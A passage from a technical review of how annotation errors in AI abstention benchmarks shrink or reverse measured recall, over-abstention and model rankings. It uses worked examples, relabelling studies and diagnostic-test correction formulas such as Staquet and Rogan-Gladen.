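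The label errors in an abstention benchmark can all be of one type. If the only errors are unanswerable questions labeled answerable, like the "unknown" cases that Ye and colleagues found in MedCalc-Bench, measured recall is correct but measured over-abstention is too high. If the only errors are answerable questions labeled unanswerable, like those Rajpurkar and colleagues counted in SQuAD 2.0, measured recall is too low and measured over-abstention is correct. At SQuAD 2.0's estimated v_U of 0.93, the careful model's measured recall would be 84% instead of 90%.

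### The same annotators on two benchmarks

The predictive values, and so the attenuation factor, change with the mix of questions. Let s be the share of questions that are truly unanswerable, Se the label's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Then:

v_U = s·Se / [s·Se + (1 − s)·(1 − Sp)]

v_A = (1 − s)·Sp / [(1 − s)·Sp + s·(1 − Se)]

Suppose annotators with 95% sensitivity and specificity label 1,000 questions, half of which are unanswerable. Then v_U and v_A are both 0.95, and the attenuation factor is 0.90.

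Now let the same annotators label 1,000 questions of which only 100 are unanswerable. They label 95 of these correctly, but they also mark 45 of the 900 answerable questions as unanswerable. v_U drops to 95/140, or 0.68. v_A rises to 855/860, or 0.99, and the attenuation factor is 0.67. The two models would measure as follows:

| | Half unanswerable | A tenth unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation factor | 0.90 | 0.67 |
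| Careful model: recall | 85.7% | 62.4% |
| Careful model: over-abstention | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Careful model: gap | 77.4 points | 57.9 points |
| Overconfident model: recall | 38.1% | 27.8% |
| Overconfident model: over-abstention | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Overconfident model: gap | 34.2 points | 25.6 points |

The models and annotators are the same on both benchmarks, and 5% of the labels are wrong in each. But on the second benchmark, the careful model appears to overclaim on 37.6% of unanswerable questions, when the true figure is 10%. Its measured over-abstention rate is almost right. Gaps measured on different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even when the benchmarks report the same annotator accuracy.

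It is tempting to use the label's Youden's J as the attenuation factor, but J is 0.90 on both benchmarks. The exact relation is:

attenuation factor = J · s(1 − s) / [q(1 − q)]

where q is the share of questions *labelled* unanswerable. The two quantities are equal when the labels contain the right proportion of unanswerable questions, as on the first benchmark. On the second, q is 14% and s is 10%, and the factor is about a quarter smaller than J.

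Balancing the benchmark after labelling doesn't raise v_U. Suppose its makers label a large pool in which a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, then randomly draw 500 questions with each label. v_U is still 0.68, so about 160 of the 500 questions labelled unanswerable have an answer. v_U depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the pool the annotators labelled.

Kochergin and Konovalov's experiments with search systems show how far v_U can fall in practice. They applied the label based on listed documents to the results of four search systems on the same 858 conversational questions, and had language models read the results to judge whether they really were insufficient. Their main judge, phi-4, found the weakest system's results insufficient for 45% of the questions and the strongest system's for 4.9%. Between those two systems, the label's v_U fell from 0.68 to 0.10. It also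 fell when other models judged the results, from 0.84 to 0.21 with a second large judge and from 0.70 to 0.21 in another model's blind audit of a smaller sample.

Kochergin and Konovalov attribute much of this drop to the falling share of insufficient results. The label also became less informative, with J falling from 0.52 to 0.15, because better systems find more answers in documents that the benchmark doesn't list. Their figures imply a v_A of about 0.95 for both the weakest and the strongest system, which puts the attenuation factor at roughly 0.6 for the weakest and 0.05 for the strongest. With a factor of 0.05, the careful model's 86-point gap would appear as about 4 points.

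Their results for model confidence look much like this. They used AUROC, the probability that a model's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen answerable case than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one, where 0.5 is chance. Menon and colleagues prove that the attenuation factor also shrinks this score's distance from 0.5. With the strongest search system, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.72 against phi-4's labels, which a factor of 0.05 would reduce to about 0.51. Against the labels based on listed documents, all three models tested scored between 0.50 and 0.54.

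Kochergin and Konovalov also compared how often each model abstained on the same question with the retrieved documents and with the listed ones. With the strongest search system, all three models appeared to abstain less often when the label marked the retrieved documents as insufficient. Random errors can shrink a positive difference but not reverse it, so some of these label errors were differential unless the models actually abstain less when the answer is missing.

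### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against a reference standard, such as a biopsy or the opinion of an expert panel, that is sometimes wrong. Questions correspond to patients, unanswerability to the disease, the label to the reference standard, and the model to the new test. The equations are identical, with a_U as the sensitivity and 1 − a_A as the specificity.

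*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the apparent sensitivity and specificity from patient counts. The work began with a clinical study that judged a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies against diagnostic criteria with a sensitivity of only 0.83 and a specificity of 0.95. Sherwin's equations are equivalent to earlier ones by Gart and Buck, who called the measured rates "co-positivity" and "co-negativity" rather than "sensitivity" and "specificity". McHugh and colleagues similarly recommend "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" when the reference is uncertain. Benchmark papers would be clearer if they did the same, because a measured recall of 81.4% is a rate of agreement with the label.

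Three worked examples show how much the factor varies. *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* (Habibzadeh, 2022) gives counts for a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 are measured as 0.71 and 0.77. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023), a classifier's true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, but they are measured as 0.50 and 0.79 when a tenth of the cases are positive. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulates a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70. The factors below follow from the accuracy of each reference and the share of positive cases.

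| Example | Reference sensitivity / specificity | Share of positive cases | True J of the test | Factor | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habibzadeh | 0.85 / 0.90 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Foody | 0.90 / 0.90 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Umemneku Chikere and colleagues | 0.90 / 0.90 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The references in the last two rows are equally accurate, but the test's measured J falls by about half in one case and a quarter in the other. Foody points out that researchers often choose sensitivity, specificity and J because these measures don't depend on how common the condition is, but that they do depend on it when the reference contains errors. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, which covered the whole range of prevalence, measured sensitivity approached its true value as the condition became more common, and measured specificity did so as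 it became rarer. On an abstention benchmark, measured recall is therefore least reliable when unanswerable questions are rare, and measured over-abstention is least reliable when they are common.

McHugh and colleagues also compared the prediction with real patients, in a trial of a blood test for sepsis. The test's J was 0.31 among the 290 patients whose diagnosis all the doctors agreed on, and 0.27 among all 447 patients, including the disputed cases. Random errors at the rate suggested by the doctors' disagreements would have lowered J from 0.31 to 0.26. The match is encouraging, but the disputed patients may have been harder for the blood test to classify, which would lower J even with perfect diagnoses.

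All of these calculations assume that the test and the reference make mistakes independently once the patient's true condition is fixed, which is the medical version of non-differential error. Sherwin considers this reasonable if the two work by different mechanisms, as a scan and a set of clinical criteria do. It is less plausible for a language model and an annotator who both read the same paragraph.

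## When do label errors change which model comes out ahead?

Random label errors shrink every model's discrimination gap by the same factor, so they don't change how models rank by gap. They can still change how models rank by over-abstention, abstention recall, F1 or accuracy. If the errors are related to how the tested models behave, the wrong model can come out ahead on any metric, including the gap.

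### What random errors leave in order

Label errors are guaranteed to preserve the order of the models' gaps only when every model answers the same questions and is scored with the same labels. The attenuation factor v_U + v_A − 1 must also be positive. If it is negative, the labels are misleading on balance and the order reverses.

Few metrics have this protection. Balanced error, the average of the overclaiming and over-abstention rates, has it because it equals (1 − gap)/2. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that balanced error is the only function of those two rates for which the best model is the same with wrong labels as with correct ones, whatever the error rates and the mix of questions. Label errors also don't change how models rank by AUROC.

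All of this holds on average, but in a finite set of questions two close models can swap places by chance. The risk is smaller than you would expect from the raw error rate, because every model is scored against the same wrong labels. If two models both abstain on a mislabelled question, the error changes both scores equally and the difference between them does not change. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can predict how a program's running time grows, simulated this by corrupting 15% of the labels 400 times and comparing 45 pairs of models. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores was 1.8 to 3.0 times as large when each model had separate label errors as when the models shared them.

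Simulations of random errors tend to show little change in model rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes 1,000 runs that randomly flipped some of an automatic judge's verdicts. The rankings stayed close to the original, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 (1 is an identical order). As the paper acknowledges, these runs do not rule out systematic bias.

### Two reversals from random errors

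Suppose all label errors are random and 95% of the "answerable" labels are correct. Model A abstains on 2% of truly answerable questions and 95% of truly unanswerable ones. Model B abstains on 4% and 30%. A is better on both counts, and it over-abstains half as often as B. But 5% of the questions labelled answerable have no answer, and A rightly abstains on nearly all of those:

A's measured over-abstention = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 95% = 6.65%

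B's measured over-abstention = 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

B appears less reluctant on this measure. A keeps its lead only if its true advantage in over-abstention is more than (1 − v_A)/v_A times its advantage in recall. When v_A is 0.95, that ratio is 1/19, so with a 65-point advantage in recall, A would need an advantage of more than about 3.4 points in over-abstention, but it has only 2.

The ranking by recall can reverse in the same way. If v_U is 0.90, a model with 80% recall and 5% over-abstention has a measured recall of 72.5%, while a model with 78% recall and 35% over-abstention has a measured recall of 73.7%. The second model scores higher because its abstentions on answerable questions mislabeled as unanswerable count as correct.

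Random label errors can reverse the order of two models on a measured rate only when one model is better on both true rates. If one model abstains more than the other on both answerable and unanswerable questions, both measured rates keep their order, since each is a weighted average of the two true rates. A model that is better on both true rates can't come out behind on both measured rates, because random errors don't change which model has the larger gap between its two abstention rates. A table that gives both rates for every model is therefore much harder to misread than a ranking by one of them.

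F1 can reverse even though it combines recall with precision. Take 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions. Model C abstains on 90% of the unanswerable ones and 10% of the answerable ones, and model D on 95% and 25%. Now let some of the answerable questions, chosen at random, carry the label "unanswerable", while all the unanswerable questions keep the right label:

| | C, correct labels | D, correct labels | C, 30% mislabelled | D, 30% mislabelled | C, 40% mislabelled | D, 40% mislabelled |
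|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.900 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.820 | 0.783 | 0.808 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Discrimination gap | 80 points | 70 points | 61.5 points | 53.8 points | 57.1 points | 50.0 points |

(Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model's choice to answer or abstain matches the label.)

With 30 answerable questions mislabelled, D abstains on 7.5 of them on average and C on 3, and F1 counts those abstentions as successes. The F1 order flips once about 22% of the answerable questions are mislabelled. That is well above the error rate Rajpurkar and colleagues found in SQuAD 2.0, but models with closer F1 scores swap at a lower error rate. If D abstained on 20% of answerable questions instead of 25%, the order would flip at 14%.

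Accuracy keeps the models in the correct order at higher error rates in this example, up to one third. If the same share, e, of answerable and unanswerable questions is mislabelled, and e is below one half, accuracy always preserves the order, because measured accuracy is then e + (1 − 2e) times true accuracy. Menon and colleagues point out this exception for training classifiers. Answerability labels seldom meet this condition, because most ways of making them produce errors mainly in one direction.

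### When models repeat the labels' mistakes

Differential errors can also reverse which of two models ranks higher by the gap. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions correctly labelled answerable and 500 labelled unanswerable, but 50 of the second group have an answer that the annotators missed because it sits deep in a long paragraph. Model E reads long paragraphs well and abstains on only 2 of those 50. Model F misses most of the same answers as the annotators and abstains on 45. On the 450 truly unanswerable questions, E abstains on 405 and F on 387. Both abstain on 25 of the 500 questions labelled answerable.

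| | E, true | F, true | E, measured | F, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 90.0% | 86.0% | 81.4% | 86.4% |
| Over-abstention rate | 4.9% | 12.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Discrimination gap | 85.1 points | 73.3 points | 76.4 points | 81.4 points |
| F1 | 0.918 | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Accuracy | 92.8% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 90.7% |

Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but E's true lead of 12 points in the gap becomes a deficit of 5, and the rankings by F1 and accuracy also reverse. F's measured gap is 8 points better than its true gap, an improvement that random errors could not produce.

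The 50 mislabelled questions are a tenth of those labelled unanswerable, so they can account for at most 10 points of the difference between two measured gaps. Here they contribute 8.6 points in F's favour, which is more than F's whole lead. If F led by 20 points, at least 10 of those would have to come from correctly labelled questions. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds for a classifier's true error rate when its mistakes and the labeller's are related.

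*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that when the chance of a wrong label varies from item to item, the best possible classifier by balanced error or F-score on labels containing errors need not be the best on the correct labels.

In medicine, a new test can look better than it is because it catches the same patients as the reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* calculates this effect for the hypothetical new test described earlier, which detects 80% of typhoid cases. The reference, a blood culture, detects 50 of every 100 patients with typhoid. If the two tests' errors were independent, the new test would be positive for 40 of those 50. If their results among the ill have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because both respond to similar traces of the bacteria, the new test is positive for 48 of those 50 and 32 of the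 other 50. Its true sensitivity is still 80%, but its sensitivity measured against the culture is 96%. Its measured Youden's J is 0.80, but the true value is 0.70.

Shared errors and attenuation can also partly cancel. Against a second reference with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, the same test's measured sensitivity is 51% if the errors are independent and 79% if their correlation is 0.7. The second figure is almost right, but only because the two biases happen to be similar in size, and the test's specificity is overestimated at 98% instead of 90%.

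Labels made by language models are especially prone to this problem because the labeller and the tested model may have learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers and compared the grades with the truth. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and the inflation was larger for some models from the judge's own provider. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models. The experiment tested judgements of correctness, not answerability, but a model that labels whether contexts are sufficient could favour related models in the same way.

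Errors in classifying responses can also differ between the models or prompts being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, and compared how often they made unsupported claims under different follow-up prompts. For each prompt, the scoring software's net error is the number of false alarms minus the number of unsupported claims it misses, divided by the total number of responses. The measured difference between two prompts is off by the difference between their net errors. The same calculation applies when comparing two models.

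On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the software had an F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would accept. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, but each rate rests on only 20 to 38 responses, so the spread could be chance. In a larger check of 300 matched cases, the software's labels showed that expressing confidence in a model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. When the reference, another language model, labeled the same cases, the rise was 2.3 points and could have been zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, so switching to the reference labels removed one apparent finding and reversed none, although no human checked those labels.

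Correcting for label error does not always restore the correct ranking of models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than scores for a single model, because a correction's assumptions may hold for one model and fail for the other, in which case the correction itself can flip the sign of the difference between their scores.

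### A label that depends on the search system

Kochergin and Konovalov provide the most direct evidence that label errors change conclusions about abstention. They tested the shortcut described earlier of labeling a context insufficient when it contains none of the documents the benchmark lists as relevant.

The four search systems range from a plain keyword search on the user's latest message to a system that combines a neural search with several keyword searches, whose queries are expanded by a language model. For every context, the judge model phi-4 labeled whether the five retrieved documents supported a reference answer. This content label replaces the shortcut's label in the comparison.

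| Search system | Questions with a listed document in the top five | Contexts without a listed document that phi-4 found sufficient | Shortcut's v_U | Contexts without a listed document that contain a near-copy of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, latest message | 28% | 28% | 0.68 | 1.6% |
| Keywords, whole conversation | 65% | 45% | 0.44 | 6.0% |
| Combined keyword searches | 77% | 68% | 0.18 | 16.4% |
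| Combined keyword and neural search | 82% | 72% | 0.10 | 9.5% |

(The contexts that phi-4 found sufficient do not include those it marked "partial". With the partial ones added, their share rises from 39% for the weakest system to 92% for the strongest. v_U also leaves out the partial cases.)

For the two strongest systems, the answer in 86% of the wrongly rejected contexts came from a document tied to the same conversation, such as another passage from the same page or a document listed for a different question. Many of these answers were in documents that the benchmark's makers had collected as misleading near-misses and never checked for the answer.

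The obvious objection is that phi-4 is too generous to documents on the right topic, and that better search systems find more of those. Kochergin and Konovalov checked the content labels in five ways:

- They counted contexts containing a near-verbatim copy of a listed document, which needs no judge at all. The last column of the table shows the result. It covers only a small part of the errors, but it rises from the weakest system to the stronger ones.
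- They repeated the labelling with another large judge, four small models and a blind audit of 250 contexts by Claude Opus 5.5. All found the same decline in v_U, though the small models were much more lenient.
- They gave the judges documents from unrelated conversations on the same subject. phi-4 called 4.1% of these sufficient and the other large judge none. Correcting for phi-4's leniency lowers the 72% in the table only to 70%.
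- They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the contexts. It answered 62% to 67% of the disputed ones correctly, against 23% to 30% of those that phi-4 also found insufficient and 1% with no documents.
- They compared phi-4 with people on MTRAG, a benchmark whose annotators recorded which passages they had rejected. phi-4 accepted 59% of the passages that people had marked relevant and 8% of the rejected ones.

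The near-copies and the answering test are the strongest evidence because neither depends on a judge's opinion of sufficiency. The answering test also suggests that phi-4 was sometimes too strict, since a small model could answer about a quarter of the questions for which phi-4 labeled the context insufficient. The individual labels remain uncertain because the audit and the two large judges agreed only moderately when choosing between yes, partial and no. The evidence supports the downward trend well, but it does not establish the exact v_U for any one system.

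Comparing abstention across search systems would be unsafe even if all these errors were random, because each system has its own labels and attenuation factor. Comparisons within a single search system are more informative, because random errors should have preserved the order by AUROC there. Kochergin and Konovalov compared ways of detecting an insufficient context, including the answering model's confidence that the question was answerable and the search engine's relevance score for its top result, which doesn't require the answering model to read anything.

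Under the shortcut's labels, a search score was the best detector for all four systems. For keyword search with the whole conversation, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best answering model. Under the content labels, a model's confidence was the best detector for all four, and Qwen3-4B reached 0.74 on that same search system. When the researchers standardised the search score within each subject area, its lead over Qwen3-4B went from +0.11 to −0.17 on that system and from +0.07 to −0.07 on the weakest system. Both changes are statistically clear. For the two strongest systems, the model's lead was too small to be sure of.

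Random errors can't do this, so these errors were differential. They arose because the shortcut's label records whether the search found a listed document, which a search engine's confidence predicts well. A team that used the shortcut to choose its detector would pick one that is good at predicting the label but worse at recognising a missing answer.

To estimate how often conclusions change, Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that such a study might report, such as which of two models refuses more often, or whether a model refuses more when the context is insufficient. Replacing the shortcut's labels with phi-4's changed the sign or statistical significance of 75 of them, or 29%. Only 13 changed sign. The other 62 gained or lost significance, which can happen when the numbers shift slightly. Replacing phi-4 with the other large judge changed the significance of 25 comparisons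 and the sign of none, so perhaps a third of the 75 changes would occur with any change of labeller, but the sign changes would not. The 258 comparisons overlap heavily and come from three models of one family, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 211 conversations. The 29% is therefore a rough indication of how often conclusions change, and it is weak evidence of how often larger models would change rank order.

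The shortcut's v_U also fell on MTRAG, where people marked the relevant passages and nobody planted misleading ones. It fell from 0.72 to 0.50 over five search systems, a smaller drop over a narrower range of search quality. For the three strongest systems, the shortcut understated Qwen3-4B's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Of the 109 contexts the shortcut wrongly rejected for one strong system, 56 contained the answer only in passages the annotators had never seen for that question. No person has checked those passages, so this part of the evidence still depends on phi-4.

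### What relabelling did to existing rankings

Researchers have corrected the labels of several benchmarks that don't test abstention and then ranked the same models again. The new rankings range from almost unchanged to nearly unrelated to the original ones.

In the best-known early study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) corrected or removed about 2,900 wrong labels among the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, and the ranking of 34 image classifiers hardly changed. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the ranking largely reversed. The large model NASNet was first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. They estimated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled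 images rose from 3% to 9%.

They suggest that larger models are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, which would be a differential error. But part of the reversal is automatic, because a prediction can't match both the old label and the new one. A model that does well on the old labels of these images must therefore do worse on the new ones. A ResNet-50 was also used to select the suspect images and propose the replacement labels, which workers then accepted or rejected, and this probably favoured models closely related to it.

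ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model kept getting wrong, has far more bad labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used a careful human relabelling of the half that comes from ImageNet and found that 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the labels still barely changed the ranking of 103 models. For that half, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, and none of the top ten models moved more than two places. For a sample of the whole benchmark, with corrections from two language models, tau was 0.90, which means that 5% of all pairs of models swapped places if there are no ties.

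The stable ranking does not show that the errors were random. When Guo rescored the best model using only the classes that people had found in each image, 26% of the answers previously marked wrong were marked right, and 13% of those previously marked right were marked wrong because they named objects that weren't there. These changes nearly cancelled, so accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The 103 models also range from older networks to ones pretrained on billions of images, so many pairs presumably differed too much in accuracy for label errors to change their order.

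Guo also found that 11.1% of the labels in ImageNet as a whole were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. A benchmark built from questions that models fail therefore collects label errors, and does so on the items where those errors interact most with the models' behaviour.

Label errors more easily change the rankings of closely matched models. POPE asks models yes/no questions about images, such as whether a picture contains a motorcycle, to test whether they report objects that aren't there, an error related to overclaiming. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel POPE's 500 images by consensus. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. They corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models.

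The rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, but the ranking by F1, the benchmark's main metric, changed substantially. The old and new F1 rankings have a rank correlation of 0.00, calculated from the published tables. For recall minus the false-positive rate, the counterpart of the discrimination gap, the correlation is 0.49.

| Model | Rank by F1, old → new | Rank by recall minus false-positive rate, old → new |
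|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 → 10 | 3 → 10 |
| Ovis2-8B | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| LLaVa-NeXT-Llama | 7 → 16 | 8 → 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 2 | 4 → 3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 → 4 | 13 → 4 |

All 17 models originally had F1 scores between 85.7% and 90.1%, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. The ranking by the gap changed less than the ranking by F1, but it still changed a good deal, whereas random label errors would have left it nearly intact. Removing the ambiguous questions explains some of this change, since it altered the test as well as the labels.

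Annotators and models seem to share some mistakes: a model is likely to confuse a scooter with a motorcycle, or parsley with broccoli, just as a person might. In the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, InternVL2.5-26B originally answered "yes" for 60 of 1,500 absent objects, or 4%. The relabelling changed about 140 "yes" labels to "no", and the model's false alarms rose to 111. It must therefore have answered "yes" for at least 51 of those 140, more than a third, whereas random label errors would predict about six.

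Rankings can also change a lot when many of the reference answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn a question into a database query. They then corrected a random sample of 100 questions from the larger development set and reran 16 systems. Individual systems moved by up to nine places, and one went from seventh to first as its accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32. A sample of 100 is small for ranking 16 systems, but before correction the same 100 questions gave a similar ranking to the full set of 1,534 (rank correlation 0.85), so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the change. Some corrections changed the question as well as the expected query, so the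 corrected test is partly a different test.

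## How can the rates be corrected with a carefully relabelled sample?

Relabelling an entire benchmark takes a lot of careful reading, so researchers can relabel an audit sample instead. They draw questions at random, read each one closely enough to trust the new label, and use the errors they find to correct the rates for the whole benchmark.

Evaluators can use the relabelled sample to estimate how often each label is wrong, then work backwards from the blended rates to the true ones. This is reliable only if the label error is non-differential. Alternatively, they can measure how much correcting the labels changes a model's score on the sample, and apply that change to the full score. This also works for differential errors.

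### Working backwards from the measured rates

Write r_U and r_A for a model's measured abstention rates on questions labelled unanswerable and answerable. The mixture equations from earlier are then:

r_U = v_U·a_U + (1 − v_U)·a_A

r_A = v_A·a_A + (1 − v_A)·a_U

Running the model gives r_U and r_A, and the audit gives v_U and v_A, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. To find a_U, multiply the first equation by v_A and the second by 1 − v_U, then subtract. The a_A terms cancel. The same steps with the roles swapped give a_A:

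a_U = [v_A·r_U − (1 − v_U)·r_A] / (v_U + v_A − 1)

a_A = [v_U·r_A − (1 − v_A)·r_U] / (v_U + v_A − 1)

The careful model from the earlier example has measured rates of 81.4% and 8.3%. Suppose auditors read 100 questions with each label and confirm 90 of the "unanswerable" labels and 95 of the "answerable" ones. Then:

a_U = (0.95 × 0.814 − 0.10 × 0.083) / 0.85 = 0.90

a_A = (0.90 × 0.083 − 0.05 × 0.814) / 0.85 = 0.04

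These are the true rates, 90% and 4%. The method, known as inversion, also works when random errors reverse the order of two models on a single rate. Model A appeared to over-abstain more than model B, at 6.65% against 5.3%, but with the right predictive values the equations give the true rates of 2% for A and 4% for B.

Inversion can't change which model has the larger discrimination gap, though, because it divides every model's measured gap by the same attenuation factor. If differential errors have put the wrong model ahead, inversion increases that model's lead. Model F, which missed the same buried answers as the annotators, had a false lead of 5.0 points over model E. Inversion with the correct predictive values (v_U = 0.90, v_A = 1) increases the lead to 5.6 points.

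Small audits also introduce sampling error, which mainly affects the over-abstention estimate. In the calculation above, a_A depends on the difference between 0.0747 and 0.0407, and the second number is proportional to the error rate of the "answerable" labels. If the auditors had found 8 errors in their 100 "answerable" labels instead of 5, the estimate would have fallen from 4% to 1.2%, and with 10 errors it would have been −0.8%. When the true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 100 contains 10 or more errors about 3% of the time.

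### Staquet, Brenner and a formula that makes things worse

Medical researchers often have no audit of their own, so they correct a new test's results using the sensitivity and specificity that earlier studies found for their reference standard. The usual method comes from a 1981 paper by Staquet and colleagues. The method solves the same mixture problem as inversion, and Sherwin showed that it is equivalent to his own equations.

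One of Sherwin's examples has 110 patients. The reference standard classifies 50 of them as ill and 60 as healthy, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, so its J is 0.75. The new test is positive for 38 of the 50 and negative for 48 of the 60, an apparent sensitivity of 0.76 and an apparent specificity of 0.80. The correction to sensitivity takes three steps:

- Estimate how many patients are truly ill. The reference should raise a false alarm for 15% of healthy patients, and allowing for that gives (50 − 0.15 × 110)/0.75 = 44.7.
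- Make the same estimate among the 50 patients with a positive new test (38 + 12): (38 − 0.15 × 50)/0.75 = 40.7.
- Divide: 40.7/44.7 = 0.91.

The same steps for healthy patients raise the specificity from 0.80 to 0.86.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared Staquet's method with one they attributed to Brenner, using simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 patients. As long as the two tests made their mistakes independently, Staquet's method recovered the true values whether the reference was better than the new test, worse or equally good. The researchers recommend samples of more than 200 patients when the reference is worse. The Brenner method left sensitivity more than 10 points too low in all three cases, and overall it did worse than no correction.

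Sherwin suspects that they misread Brenner. He argues that Brenner's equations predict the apparent rates from the true ones. The algebra supports him, because the formula in the comparison is the mixture equation. Applying it to measured rates, which are already blended, adds the distortion a second time. It would turn the careful model's measured rates of 81.4% and 8.3% into 74.1% and 12.0%, both further from the truth. In a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in HIV patients, the apparent sensitivity was 0.65. Staquet's method raised it to 0.89 and the other formula lowered it to 0.50, so the choice of formula could determine whether doctors use the test.

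Staquet's method fails when the borrowed accuracy figures don't fit the data. In a study of early tooth decay, the reference test was visual inspection by dentists, which classified 92% of teeth as decayed. Earlier studies had put its sensitivity at about 80%. An inspection that catches 80% of decayed teeth and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones can flag at most 80% of any set of teeth, so the method estimated that 120% of the teeth in the study were decayed. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn that the method can give impossible results when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases are positive. They also found that it performed poorly when the two tests tended to make the same mistakes, as we would expect from models E and F.

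Auditing the benchmark itself avoids the need to borrow error rates.

### The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects a share

The first of the three steps above is a well-known formula in its own right. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. With s for the true share of unanswerable questions and Se and Sp for the label's sensitivity and specificity, the share labelled unanswerable, q, adds up correct labels and false alarms:

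q = s·Se + (1 − s)·(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in s gives q = (1 − Sp) + s·(Se + Sp − 1), and so:

s = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If annotators with 95% sensitivity and specificity label 140 of 1,000 questions unanswerable, the formula gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 0.10, so about 100 of the questions are actually unanswerable.

The formula corrects any share measured by an imperfect yes/no classifier, including the share of responses that a judge model marks as correct or as abstentions. AbstentionBench's judge caught 83% of real abstentions, and its published figures imply a specificity of about 91%. If it classifies 60% of a model's responses as abstentions, the corrected share is (0.60 + 0.91 − 1)/0.74, or 69%. This assumes that the judge is as accurate on this model as on the two models used to test it.

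The Rogan-Gladen formula does not correct rates that are conditional on answerability, such as abstention recall. Label errors change which questions these rates cover, so correcting them requires the two-by-two calculation above. The formula is easy to misapply here because the inputs look right. If the running example has 500 questions with each label, the label's sensitivity is 0.947 and its specificity is 0.905. Using these values in the formula with the careful model's measured rates gives a recall of 84% and an over-abstention rate of −1%, when the true rates are 90% and 4%.

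Even for a simple share, the error rates must be weighted the same way the benchmark weights its questions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with estimating how much of what users see on a platform breaks its rules. The correction formula is exact when the error rates are known, but if the classifier makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, error rates from an ordinary validation set will give the wrong correction. A benchmark that averages scores over datasets of different sizes has a similar problem, because a small, badly labelled dataset counts for more in the average than in a pooled audit.

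Because the correction divides by J, it also magnifies random noise. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human calibration labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judged responses. None of seven judges reached the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

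### Adding the average error found in the audit

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the result based on the imperfect labels and corrects it by the average error that the audit finds in those labels. It doesn't estimate the label's sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on several scientific problems. In every one, the interval based on uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value.

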